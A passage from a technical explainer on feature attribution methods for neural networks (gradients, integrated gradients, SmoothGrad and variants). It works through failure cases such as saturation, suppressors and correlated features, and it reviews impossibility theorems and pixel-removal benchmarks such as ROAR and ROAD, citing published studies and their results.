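| Mild cases | 2 of 20 die | 12 of 80 die |
| All cases | 22 of 100 die | 22 of 100 die |

If the drug causes the difference within each row, it halves the death rate in severe cases and cuts it by a third in mild ones. Yet treatment has no association with death overall, so a method with the statistical association property would give it no importance. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a feature is associated with the target if and only if it has a causal effect on it, provided that the feature's values are assigned at random, as they are in a clinical trial but rarely in hospital records.

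### When the model ignores a duplicate

A map that is faithful to the model can also leave out an informative feature. Raskutti and colleagues consider two identical features, x₁ = x₂, that both equal the target. The models f(x) = x₂ and f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ both predict the target perfectly on every input that can occur. For the input (2, 2) and a zero baseline, IG gives (0, 2) for the first model and (1, 1) for the second. A scientist who saw only the first map might conclude that x₁ has nothing to do with the target. The activation pattern is (1, 1) for both models.

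Sundararajan and his co-authors acknowledged this problem in 2016. They wrote that when two features often occur together, a model can put weight on either or both, and the attributions will reflect that weighting. They regarded this as a limitation of the task itself, affecting every method that assigns scores to raw inputs.

The two models differ only on inputs where the copies disagree, and such inputs never occur. The path from (0, 0) to (2, 2) contains only realistic inputs, but the derivative at each point measures what would happen if one copy changed without the other. Freiesleben and König object to Chen and colleagues' phrase "true to the model" for a similar reason. They argue that models are unreliable on inputs unlike any they have seen, so their behaviour there is usually of little interest, except in debugging and robustness checks. For instance, if one copy might become corrupted,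 it matters which one the model reads.

Ewald and colleagues produced both errors in one simulation with five features and 10,000 samples. The features x₁ and x₂ were nearly identical and unrelated to the target. The feature x₄ was a noisy copy of x₃, and the target depended on x₄ and x₅. They fitted a linear model with interaction terms, which explained 99.7% of the variance in the target, and scored each feature by shuffling its values and measuring how much the prediction error grew. This method missed x₃, which is informative, presumably because the model relied mainly on x₄.

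The scores also gave importance to x₁ and x₂, because the fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which nearly cancels on real data. Unlike a suppressor, this term removes no noise from anything else, so it is an accident of fitting. It would still add 0.36 to the model's gradient with respect to x₁ and subtract 0.36 from its gradient with respect to x₂.

One remedy is to choose a model that spreads weight across correlated features. In their simulation with 40 relevant genes, Chen and colleagues first used the lasso, a penalty that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. When they switched to the elastic net, which spreads the weight, the SHAP variant that is true to the model recovered more of the relevant genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas computing the variant that is true to the data took six hours on a laptop. Researchers can therefore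 make a map of the model more useful for discovery by choosing the model for that purpose, although spreading the weight does not remove suppressors.

### A benchmark on brain scans

Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, compared the two kinds of faithfulness on real data. For each of three datasets, they trained ten networks to recognise what a person was doing or experiencing from functional MRI, which tracks activity in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. They tested the networks on people whose scans were not in the training data.

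| Dataset | People | States to distinguish | Mean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat and social rejection | 58 | 2 | 89.3% |
| Movements of hands, feet and tongue | 44 | 5 | 96.2% |
| Viewing bodies, faces, places and tools | 44 | 4 | 77.8% |

To measure faithfulness to the model, they set the voxels that a map ranked highest to zero, up to half of the brain, and recorded the point where accuracy first fell to chance. An earlier fall counted as greater faithfulness. They then compared the maps with two other sources of evidence on brain activity: a standard analysis that tests each voxel separately for association with the mental state, and a prediction from NeuroQuery, a tool based on 13,459 published brain-imaging papers.

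The nine methods split into two groups. IG, gradient times input, LRP and two versions of DeepLift, which also compares the input with a reference, were more faithful to the model but agreed less with the other evidence. Gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and two other gradient-based methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCam, showed the reverse. For example, when people looked at faces, most methods highlighted the fusiform face area, a region known to respond to faces. The standard analysis also found activity in parts of the temporal and parietal lobes, which gradient saliency and SmoothGrad highlighted but IG did not.

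Thomas and colleagues attribute the split to redundancy. Activity in neighbouring voxels is strongly correlated, so a network can identify a state from some of them without using the rest. This is plausible, but they did not vary redundancy to test it. Redundancy also cannot be the whole explanation. Gradient saliency gives zero to any voxel the network ignores completely, so the additional voxels in its maps must have had some influence on the output.

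The faithfulness test also favours the first group. Setting a voxel to zero removes its contribution to the output. Gradient times input measures that contribution exactly in a linear model, and IG measures it when the baseline is zero (Thomas and colleagues averaged the results from two baselines, zero and an average scan). Gradient saliency instead measures sensitivity and has no sign, so its top-ranked voxels can include evidence against the correct state. Its poor result shows that it is a bad guide to which voxels to delete, but it may still report the network's derivatives correctly.

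Thomas and colleagues recommend methods that use a reference, such as DeepLift and IG, to researchers who want to understand the network, and gradient-based methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, to those who want to understand the brain. The second recommendation has weaker support because one of the two benchmarks was the voxel-by-voxel analysis. That analysis can miss voxels that are informative only in combination, so a map that correctly highlighted them would score lower. Researchers can also run the analysis directly, without a network, and Thomas and colleagues advise comparing any map with it.

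## How nonlinearity distorts gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient at one point describes the whole function in a linear model, but in a deep network it changes from one input to the next. Gradient saliency uses the gradient at a single point and integrated gradients averages it along a single line, so both can miss or exaggerate what the network does elsewhere. This matters even to a user who only wants to understand the model.

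### Saturation

Consider a function of one input that rises and then levels off:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a standard operation in image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient saliency gives the input no importance, although setting x to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and his co-authors used this function to argue for integrated gradients (IG), which multiplies the average gradient between a baseline and the input by the distance between them. On the path from a baseline of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. The average is ½, so the IG score is ½ × 2 = 1, which equals the whole change in output.

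The flat stretch contributes nothing to IG in this example, but it can contribute a lot in image networks, as Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found. They took 2,500 ImageNet photographs and divided each path at the point where the output for the correct class had covered 90% of its total change. By completeness, the scores from the saturated stretch after that point sum to only 10% of the change. Yet those scores were larger than the ones from before it:

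| Network | Average position of the dividing point | Size of saturated scores relative to earlier ones | Similarity of full IG to saturated part | Similarity of full IG to earlier part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% of the path | 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

(Size here is the length of the vector of scores, and a similarity of 1 means that two maps are identical apart from scale.)

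Two more inputs are enough to reproduce the effect. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + x₂ − x₃ at the input (2, 2, 2), with a zero baseline:

| Part of the path | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Second half | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Whole path | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |

The output stops changing halfway along the integration path, but x₂ and x₃ continue to have equal and opposite effects on it. These effects cancel in the sum of the attributions, but in the map each feature's attribution keeps growing in magnitude. The derivatives are all correct and completeness holds, so checking them would not reveal the problem.

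Miglani and colleagues propose Split IG, which keeps only the scores from before the dividing point. On Inception-v3, perturbing the image changed Split IG maps slightly less than full IG maps (0.53 against 0.57 on a relative scale), and Split IG's pixel ranking did better in a pixel-removal test. Split IG equals ordinary IG for a faded copy of the image, which on Inception-v3 has, on average, only 28% of the original's contrast with the baseline. The map therefore explains how the network comes to recognise a faint image and omits whatever the network responds to only at higher contrast.

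The amount of saturation also depends on which output the user explains. Miglani and colleagues used the logit, a class's raw score before the softmax function converts it to a probability. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. In a gradient saliency map, it rescales every pixel equally, so the ranking stays the same. In IG, it reduces the contribution from parts of the path where the network is nearly certain, but it has little such effect if the probability levels off at 0.6. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output along the path before they interpret the map.

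### Flat regions

IG recovers from saturation when its path crosses the slope, but the whole path can be flat. Suppose that x₁ measures the evidence for a dog, x₂ measures the strength of a watermark, and the network computes

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − ½)

The output is ½ for a dog without a watermark, (1, 0), and 0 for a dog with one, (1, 1). The watermark alone switches off the detection, but the gradient and IG maps for (1, 1) are both blank. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs rise together, so x₁ − x₂ stays at 0 and the ReLU never becomes active. Every gradient on the path is therefore zero, and so are both IG scores. Completeness holds because the output is 0 at both ends.

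If the user instead uses (1, 0) as the baseline, which is the same picture without the watermark, IG gives x₂ a score of −½. But the user must already suspect the watermark to choose that baseline.

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for language models and add second derivatives, which measure how fast the gradient changes. These are unlikely to help in a really flat region. The paper's example is log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth relative of ReLU, for very negative z. At z = −10, its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. In the watermark example, the second derivatives are exactly zero. HETA also masks each word or word fragment and measures how much the prediction changes. A similar masking step would find the watermark.

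### Shattered gradients and curvature

The opposite problem is a gradient that changes too quickly. The function

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂))

is a plain sum with a tiny ripple. The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it is so steep that it dominates the gradient:

| Input | Output | Gradient | IG, baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2.000 | (11, −9) | (11, −9) |
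| (1, 0.99686) | 1.997 | (−9, 11) | (1.00, 1.00) |

Moving one input by 0.003 barely changes the output, but it swaps the two gradients and changes the IG map completely. IG averages out the ripple only if the path crosses it. The two inputs stay equal along the path to (1, 1), so the gradient is the same at every point. When the path ends at the shifted point instead, the difference between the inputs passes through half a wave, and the ripple's contributions cancel.

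*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) cites research showing that a deep network's gradients come to resemble white noise as layers are added, an effect called "shattering". One cause is ReLU, which divides the input space into regions where the network is linear. The gradient jumps at every border between these regions.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested how the sharp bend in ReLU affects gradient maps by replacing it with versions that bend more gradually. They trained otherwise identical networks on three image datasets, ten times per setting. Sharper bends produced more fine-grained speckle in the maps. Speckle can therefore correctly describe the network's function, so scattered bright pixels in the background are weak evidence of a problem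 with the data.

Two bounds from 2026 make the role of curvature explicit. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, consider a single-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), where H is a smooth function of the weighted sum. If the input moves by η, then

change in gradient ≤ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖η‖

change in IG ≤ (max|H′| · ‖w‖ + ½ max|H″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − x′‖) · ‖η‖

Here ‖·‖ is the length of a vector, H′ is the slope of H and H″ its curvature. The same argument works for any smooth network if L_f stands for the largest possible length of its gradient and L_g for the fastest rate at which the gradient can change:

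change in gradient ≤ L_g ‖η‖

change in IG ≤ (L_f + ½ L_g ‖x − x′‖) ‖η‖

IG multiplies the difference x − x′ by an average gradient, and the perturbation affects both. The L_f term accounts for the change in the difference, and the L_g term accounts for the change in the average gradient. The L_g term contains ½ because the perturbation moves the end of the path by η but leaves the start fixed. This term also grows with the distance from the baseline, so IG can be less stable when the baseline is far from the input.

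These are upper bounds, and the actual change may be much smaller. They don't apply to an ordinary ReLU network, because its gradient jumps and so has no finite L_g.

### How the baseline changes IG in a nonlinear model

In a linear model, changing the baseline value of one feature affects only that feature's score. This is no longer true once features interact. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (2, 1), the output is 2 and the scores are:

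| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

x₁ has a baseline value of 0 in every row, but its score ranges from 0 to the entire output. The gradient with respect to x₁ is x₂, so the average gradient depends on the baseline value of x₂. Sundararajan et al. recommend a baseline with an output near zero, but all three baselines meet this condition.

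The credit each input gets also depends on the path. If x₁ moves from 0 to 2 before x₂ leaves 0, x₂ gets all the credit, and if the order is reversed, x₁ does. The straight line splits the credit equally. Sarpong and Commey treat the reference and the path as part of the definition of an attribution method and ask researchers to report both with any map.

### A suppressor in an XOR problem

An interaction can also hide which features are informative. Gjølbye and colleagues combine a suppressor with an XOR problem, in which the class depends on whether two signals have the same sign. The signals s₁ and s₂ and the noise d are independent, and the model observes

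x₁ = s₁ + d

x₂ = s₂ − d

x₃ = d

The label is +1 if s₁s₂ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The best classifier uses x₃ to clean both signals and then multiplies them:

f(x) = (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃) = s₁s₂

Its gradient is (s₂, s₁, s₁ − s₂). As in the linear case, the gradient must be perpendicular to the direction in which noise moves the inputs, here (1, −1, 1), so x₃ gets nonzero weight unless the two signals are equal.

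With s₁ = 2, s₂ = 0.5 and d = 1, the input is (3, −0.5, 1) and the output is 1. The gradient is (0.5, 2, 1.5), so the suppressor outranks x₁. On the path from a zero baseline the gradient grows in proportion to α, which makes its average half of its final value, or (0.25, 1, 0.75). Multiplying by the inputs gives IG scores of

(0.75, −0.5, 0.75)

The suppressor ties with x₁, and x₂ has a negative score although its signal supports the positive class.

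Inputs like this are common. If s₁ and s₂ follow standard normal distributions, the mean absolute gradient is 1.13 for the suppressor and 0.80 for each of the other features. The suppressor's gradient is the largest of the three whenever s₁ and s₂ have opposite signs, because |s₁ − s₂| is then the sum of their magnitudes, and it is never the largest when the signs agree. Gradient saliency therefore ranks x₃ first for every input of class −1 and for no input of class +1. A user could easily conclude that x₃ indicates class −1, although it is pure noise.

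Testing each feature for association with the label doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help with the two coins whose product is the target. s₂ is equally likely to be positive or negative at every value of x₁, so both labels are equally likely too, and the same holds for x₂ and x₃. Under the statistical association property, a model that classifies perfectly therefore has no acceptable map.

Testing pairs does separate them. Together, x₁ and x₂ are associated with the label, whereas x₃ paired with either one reveals a single clean signal and still leaves the label a coin flip. But an image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 1.3 billion pairs, and a real problem may involve larger groups. (PatternLocal, the method of Gjølbye and colleagues, gives x₃ a score of zero in this example.)

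IG gives the right answer if the baseline is (1, −1, 1), which has the same noise as the input but no signals. x₃ then does not change along the path, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5, 0). For an image, this baseline would be the same photograph with the animal removed but the watermark and sensor noise intact. Constructing it requires already knowing which part of the input is noise.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

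The functions in these examples were chosen to cause problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that such functions exist for the whole class of attribution methods that are complete and linear, which includes IG and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The theorems also assume that the set of possible models includes functions that bend in the right places. According to the paper, neural networks easily meet this condition.

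Two functions of one input show the core of the argument:

A(x) = x

B(x) = 3x − 4 ReLU(x − 1)

Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 2, so with a baseline of 0, any complete method must give x a score of 2 in both. But near x = 2, raising x raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. A user who predicts a rise whenever the score is positive will be right about A and wrong about B. No rule based on the score can do better than guessing on this pair, because even a user who answers partly at random will be right about A exactly as often as they are wrong about B. If a model adds up a separate function for each feature, IG scores each feature by the change in its own function, so the same construction works with any number of features.

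The theorems apply to practical questions about how the output responds to changes near an input, whether a model relies on a spurious feature, and which changes would help a rejected applicant. A third function, C(x) = 2x − 2 ReLU(x − 1), also gets a score of 2 but is constant for x above 1. If x is the strength of a watermark, we cannot tell from the score whether making the watermark slightly fainter would change the output.

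The result is a worst case over all models in the class. It shows that completeness and linearity do not guarantee success, not that IG fails on most trained networks. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That is a different claim, and IG does satisfy both completeness and linearity.

The theorems don't apply to gradient saliency because it is not complete. At x = 2, the derivatives of A and B are 1 and −1, which correctly predict the effect of a sufficiently small change in x. In the ripple example, however, the change must be smaller than about 0.001.

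A second option is to restrict the models. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study how much an explanation narrows down the functions that the model could be. They call an explanation informative if the functions that match both it and the prediction form a less complex set than those that match the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels. If the model could be any differentiable function, its gradient at one point is not informative, because the function can take almost any value a short distance away. The gradient becomes informative if the model's gradients and curvature are known to be low. A developer could also guarantee that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

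The third option is to query the model directly. Bilodeau and colleagues argue that once a user has a concrete question, repeated evaluations of the model can answer it. Checking whether removing a watermark changes a prediction takes two evaluations. Estimating how often random changes within some range lower the output takes 1,000 evaluations for an accuracy of about three percentage points. The number of evaluations needed rises steeply if the user does not know which features to ask about, and finding those features is the main reason to want a map.

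*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a separate result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This is because equally good models can rely on different features, as in the earlier example of duplicates, so retraining can reverse the ranking even when the input stays the same.

### Which repairs address which problem

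Most proposed repairs aim at noisy or unstable maps, and some succeed. The XOR example is a useful check on them because its function has no ripples and no saturation, so a repair for noise has nothing to fix:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Split IG | 0.68 | −0.45 | 0.68 |
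| IDGI | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| ERIG, temperature 3 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| IG, baseline with the same noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

SmoothGrad addresses shattering by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the input. The result is the gradient of a smoother function, the model's average output under that noise. In the ripple example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 brings the gradient to within about 0.001 of (1, 1) at both inputs. The smoothed gradient predicts the effect of raising x₁ by 0.1 much better than the raw gradient does, but is less accurate for changes of 0.0001.

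Mehrpanah and colleagues call the difference between the two functions' explanations the "explanation gap". *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that some noise remains in SmoothGrad maps even in the theoretical limit. SmoothGrad also does little to correct saturation unless the noise is large enough to move the input out of the flat region. In the XOR problem, it doesn't change the gradient, because the gradient is linear in the inputs and symmetric noise averages out.

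Other repairs change the path. Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, describe two of them. Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, which removes the need to pick a colour for the baseline. Guided IG looks for a path on which the features' contributions, counted without their signs, have the smallest total. This reduces the cancellation that fills IG maps with noise, but it can make a suppressor look more important. In the XOR example, one path from (0, 0, 0) to (3, −0.5, 1) has four steps:

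1. Lower x₂ to −0.5. The output stays at 0.
2. Raise x₃ to 0.5. The output rises to 0.06 and returns to 0.
3. Raise x₁ to 3. The output stays at 0.
4. Raise x₃ to 1. The output rises to 1.

The unsigned contributions total 1.125 on this path and 2 on the straight line, so this path is better by Guided IG's criterion. The path gives the suppressor a score of 1 and both informative features 0. Guided IG's search might find a different path, but nothing in the criterion prevents it from choosing this one.

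Yang and colleagues' method, IDGI, keeps IG's path but changes the weights. At each step, it divides the change in output among the features in proportion to their squared gradients. Where the output is flat, there is no change to divide, so IDGI largely removes the saturated contributions that Miglani and colleagues found. For the two sensors that read 11 and 10, it gives scores of 0.5 and 0.5 instead of IG's 11 and −10. The heartbeat no longer dominates the map, but IDGI credits half of the brain signal to a sensor that records none of it. Because squaring discards the sign of the gradient, the map also no longer shows that the model subtracts the second sensor. IDGI is not linear, so the theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues do not cover it directly, but in the one-input example completeness forces it to give A and B the same score.

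Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients (ERIG), from Myana and colleagues, also divides up each change in output, but with weights that stay closer to equal. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how close. They prove that, for small perturbations, the change in an ERIG map is at most

(L_f + ½ L_g ‖x − x′‖) ‖η‖ · (1 + R(τ))

where R(τ) shrinks towards zero as the temperature rises. The part before the dot is the same as the bound for ordinary IG above. The theorem therefore shows that a higher temperature tightens ERIG's guarantee, but not that ERIG is more stable than IG.

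The evidence for that comes from experiments. Myana and colleagues perturbed 100 ImageNet images and recorded the largest change in each map. On the network ResNet101 they found:

| Method | Absolute change in the map | Relative change in the map per relative change in the image |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.687 | 30.3 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 88.4 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 12.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 |
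| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 |

By the absolute measure, ERIG is about 8,000 times as stable as IG. Much of that difference comes from ERIG's smaller scores, since it spreads the output thinly over all the pixels. ERIG is still 28 times as stable by the relative measure, which corrects for the size of the scores. By this measure, Blur IG and IDGI were more stable than IG on all six networks in the main comparison, while Guided IG was less stable than IG on four of them.

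Stability alone is weak evidence that a map is good, because a map that gave every pixel the same score would be extremely stable but useless. ERIG's maps do contain information, because they overlapped with object outlines better than the other methods' maps did and ranked pixels about as well as IDGI's. But overlap with the object shows little about how a map treats an artifact in the background, which a map faithful to the model may have to mark as important.

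Adversarial training changes the model instead of the map. During training, an algorithm searches for the small perturbation of each image that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the perturbed image correctly, which discourages steep ripples. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with an extra layer that blurs the network's internal features. On all three datasets, adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under noise added to the image.

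Adversarial training also worsened the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the output, for which lower is better. For gradient maps on the CIFAR-10 dataset, the ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Bhusal and colleagues interpret this as a sign that maps fluctuate while predictions stay the same. Part of the increase may come from the denominator, since adversarial training makes the output change less. Blurring the internal features lowered the ratio for both gradient saliency and IG on every dataset, but it always stayed higher than with ordinary training.

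The more stable maps also came from less accurate models. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues showed gradient maps from CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. On a five-point scale, the students' average trust in the model's classification was 2.02 with ordinary training and 3.08 with adversarial training, although the adversarially trained models were about ten percentage points less accurate on both datasets.

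Adversarial training does not reliably remove suppressors either. In a linear model, shifting every pixel by up to ε can lower the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such shifts therefore works much like a penalty on large weights. The penalties that Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues tried still left large weights on the corner that contained only noise.

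## Testing an explanation by removing inputs

Several of the studies described so far judged a map by erasing the patches or voxels it ranked highest and measuring how quickly the model's performance dropped. If a map highlights the parts of the input that the model relies on, erasing them should reduce performance more than erasing other parts. Researchers can run this test on any dataset because they don't need to know the right explanation in advance.

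### Deletion, insertion and infidelity

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Compute a map for an image and rank the pixels from most to least important.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a neutral filling, such as black, the average colour or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the unchanged model on the damaged image and record its confidence in the original class.
4. Repeat with larger shares of pixels until none are left, and plot confidence against the share removed.

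The score is the area under this curve, and lower is better. Some researchers record accuracy over many images instead of confidence. Others remove the least important pixels first, in which case a good map keeps the curve high for as long as possible.

Sarpong and Commey point out that every attribution method must define what it means for a feature to be absent. So must a deletion test, where the value that replaces the removed features plays the same role as the baseline in IG. If that value is black, for example, "removing" a black watermark leaves the image unchanged, however much the model relies on the watermark.

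The insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels, most important first. The faster the model's confidence recovers, the better the explanation scores.

Infidelity needs no ranking. It compares the changes in output that a map predicts with the changes that actually occur when random noise e shifts the input. Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026), define it as the average over e of

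(e·g − [f(x) − f(x − e)])²

where g is the map and e·g is the predicted change. For f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, the gradient (2, −1) predicts every change exactly, so its infidelity is 0. At the input (3, 4), the IG scores are 6 and −4. If the two components of e are independent with variance σ², the infidelity of IG is (6 − 2)²σ² + (−4 + 1)²σ² = 25σ². IG has made no mistake here, because infidelity with small noise measures sensitivity and IG measures contributions.

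### Damage that the model has never seen

Removing pixels from a photograph can leave it full of grey holes, unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail on it whichever pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's failure therefore came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from missing information.

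Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, try to put a limit on the resulting error. They remove pixels in both orders and measure the accumulated loss of accuracy, which they call F for most important first and U for least important first. Each loss has one part due to missing information and another due to the strange look of the damaged image. The limit on the second part of F comes from two measurements:

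- Removing the least important pixels does little harm. Since missing information cannot improve accuracy (they assume), the strange look can account for at most the whole of U. They use the U of SmoothGrad-Squared, a variant of SmoothGrad, because it is the smallest.
- Holes in important places may have a more harmful shape. To check, they damage each image with masks computed for other images and shifted by 10 to 100 pixels. Such a mask contains no information about the image, so any extra loss in the most-important-first order must come from the shape of the holes. They add this extra loss to U.

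The results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with up to 40% of the pixels blurred, were as follows (losses in hundredths):

| Ranking | Total loss F | Most that the strange look can explain | Loss from missing information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.1 | 3.0 | 5.1 to 8.1 |
| Gradient | 12.6 | 1.7 | 10.9 to 12.6 |
| IG | 14.8 | 1.6 | 13.2 to 14.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 16.8 | 1.0 | 15.8 to 16.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 17.3 | 1.0 | 16.3 to 17.3 |

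By this estimate, the error is too small to change the order, except between the two versions of SmoothGrad. But the estimate assumes that a shifted mask does as much accidental damage as the original. The true error could be larger, because a mask that follows a dog's outline leaves a dog-shaped blur, while the same mask moved onto grass and sky does not.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues deal with the problem by training and testing networks on images altered in the same way. In their test, remove and retrain (ROAR), they rank the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, and train new networks from scratch. If accuracy still falls, the removed pixels must have held information that the rest of the image lacks.

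They tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of birds) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes), training five ResNet-50 networks for each combination of method, dataset and share removed. As controls, they used a random ranking and a filter that marks edges, neither of which depends on the model. After removal of the top 90% of pixels, the accuracies were:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
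|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 63.5% | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| IG | 68.2% | 60.3% | 80.9% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of gradients) | 11.1% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad (of gradients) | 10.4% | 9.2% | 15.7% |

A better ranking leaves lower accuracy once its top pixels are removed, and by this measure gradients, IG and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking. Plain SmoothGrad did even worse when applied to gradients or IG. On Birdsnap, networks that never saw the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were right 65.0% of the time, almost as often as with whole photographs. Only SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squared scores from the noisy copies, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the scores across the copies,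 clearly beat the random ranking.

The signs of the scores explain part of the poor result. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so the last tenth of pixels left in each image had the most negative scores. But a pixel with a large negative gradient affects the output as much as one with a large positive gradient. When they squared the scores first, which ranks pixels by absolute value, the three basic methods did slightly better than random. The squared result is more relevant to gradient saliency, which usually discards the sign.

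### When the shape of a hole reveals the class

Retraining creates a new problem. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) give the example of a network trained to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the test erases it and leaves a hole in its place. The retrained network can infer the side from the position of the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a very poor score.

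A watermark could produce the same result. If a map correctly highlights a watermark in the corner of the dog pictures and something else in the cat pictures, removing the highlighted pixels leaves a hole in the corner that identifies the dog pictures.

Rong and colleagues express this with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With C for the class, M for the mask of removed pixels and x′ for the damaged image,

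I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask adds once the damaged image is known. When the holes are filled with a constant, they are visible in the damaged image, so the third term is zero and the left side includes all the information in the mask.

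The masks can leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a network only on masks from a SmoothGrad version of IG, without any pixel values, and it classified almost 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. A network trained on the full images reached 85%. Because a random mask leaks nothing about the class, the leak also makes real methods look worse compared with a random ranking.

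Their remedy, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the missing pixels harder to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four that share a side by 1/6 each and the four at the corners by 1/12 each. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, it solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise exact averages.

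They ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 under different versions of the test and calculated the correlations between the rankings:

| Versions compared | Constant filling | Noisy averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most vs least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most vs least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With vs without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
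| With vs without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a constant value, the removal order completely changed which methods scored well. When they were filled with noisy averages, retraining made so little difference that ROAD omits it, which cuts the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. The SmoothGrad version of IG rose from last to first among four versions of IG when the most important pixels were removed first. This casts doubt on ROAR's poor result for plain SmoothGrad. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that ROAD works only for images, because the filling relies on neighbouring pixels being similar.

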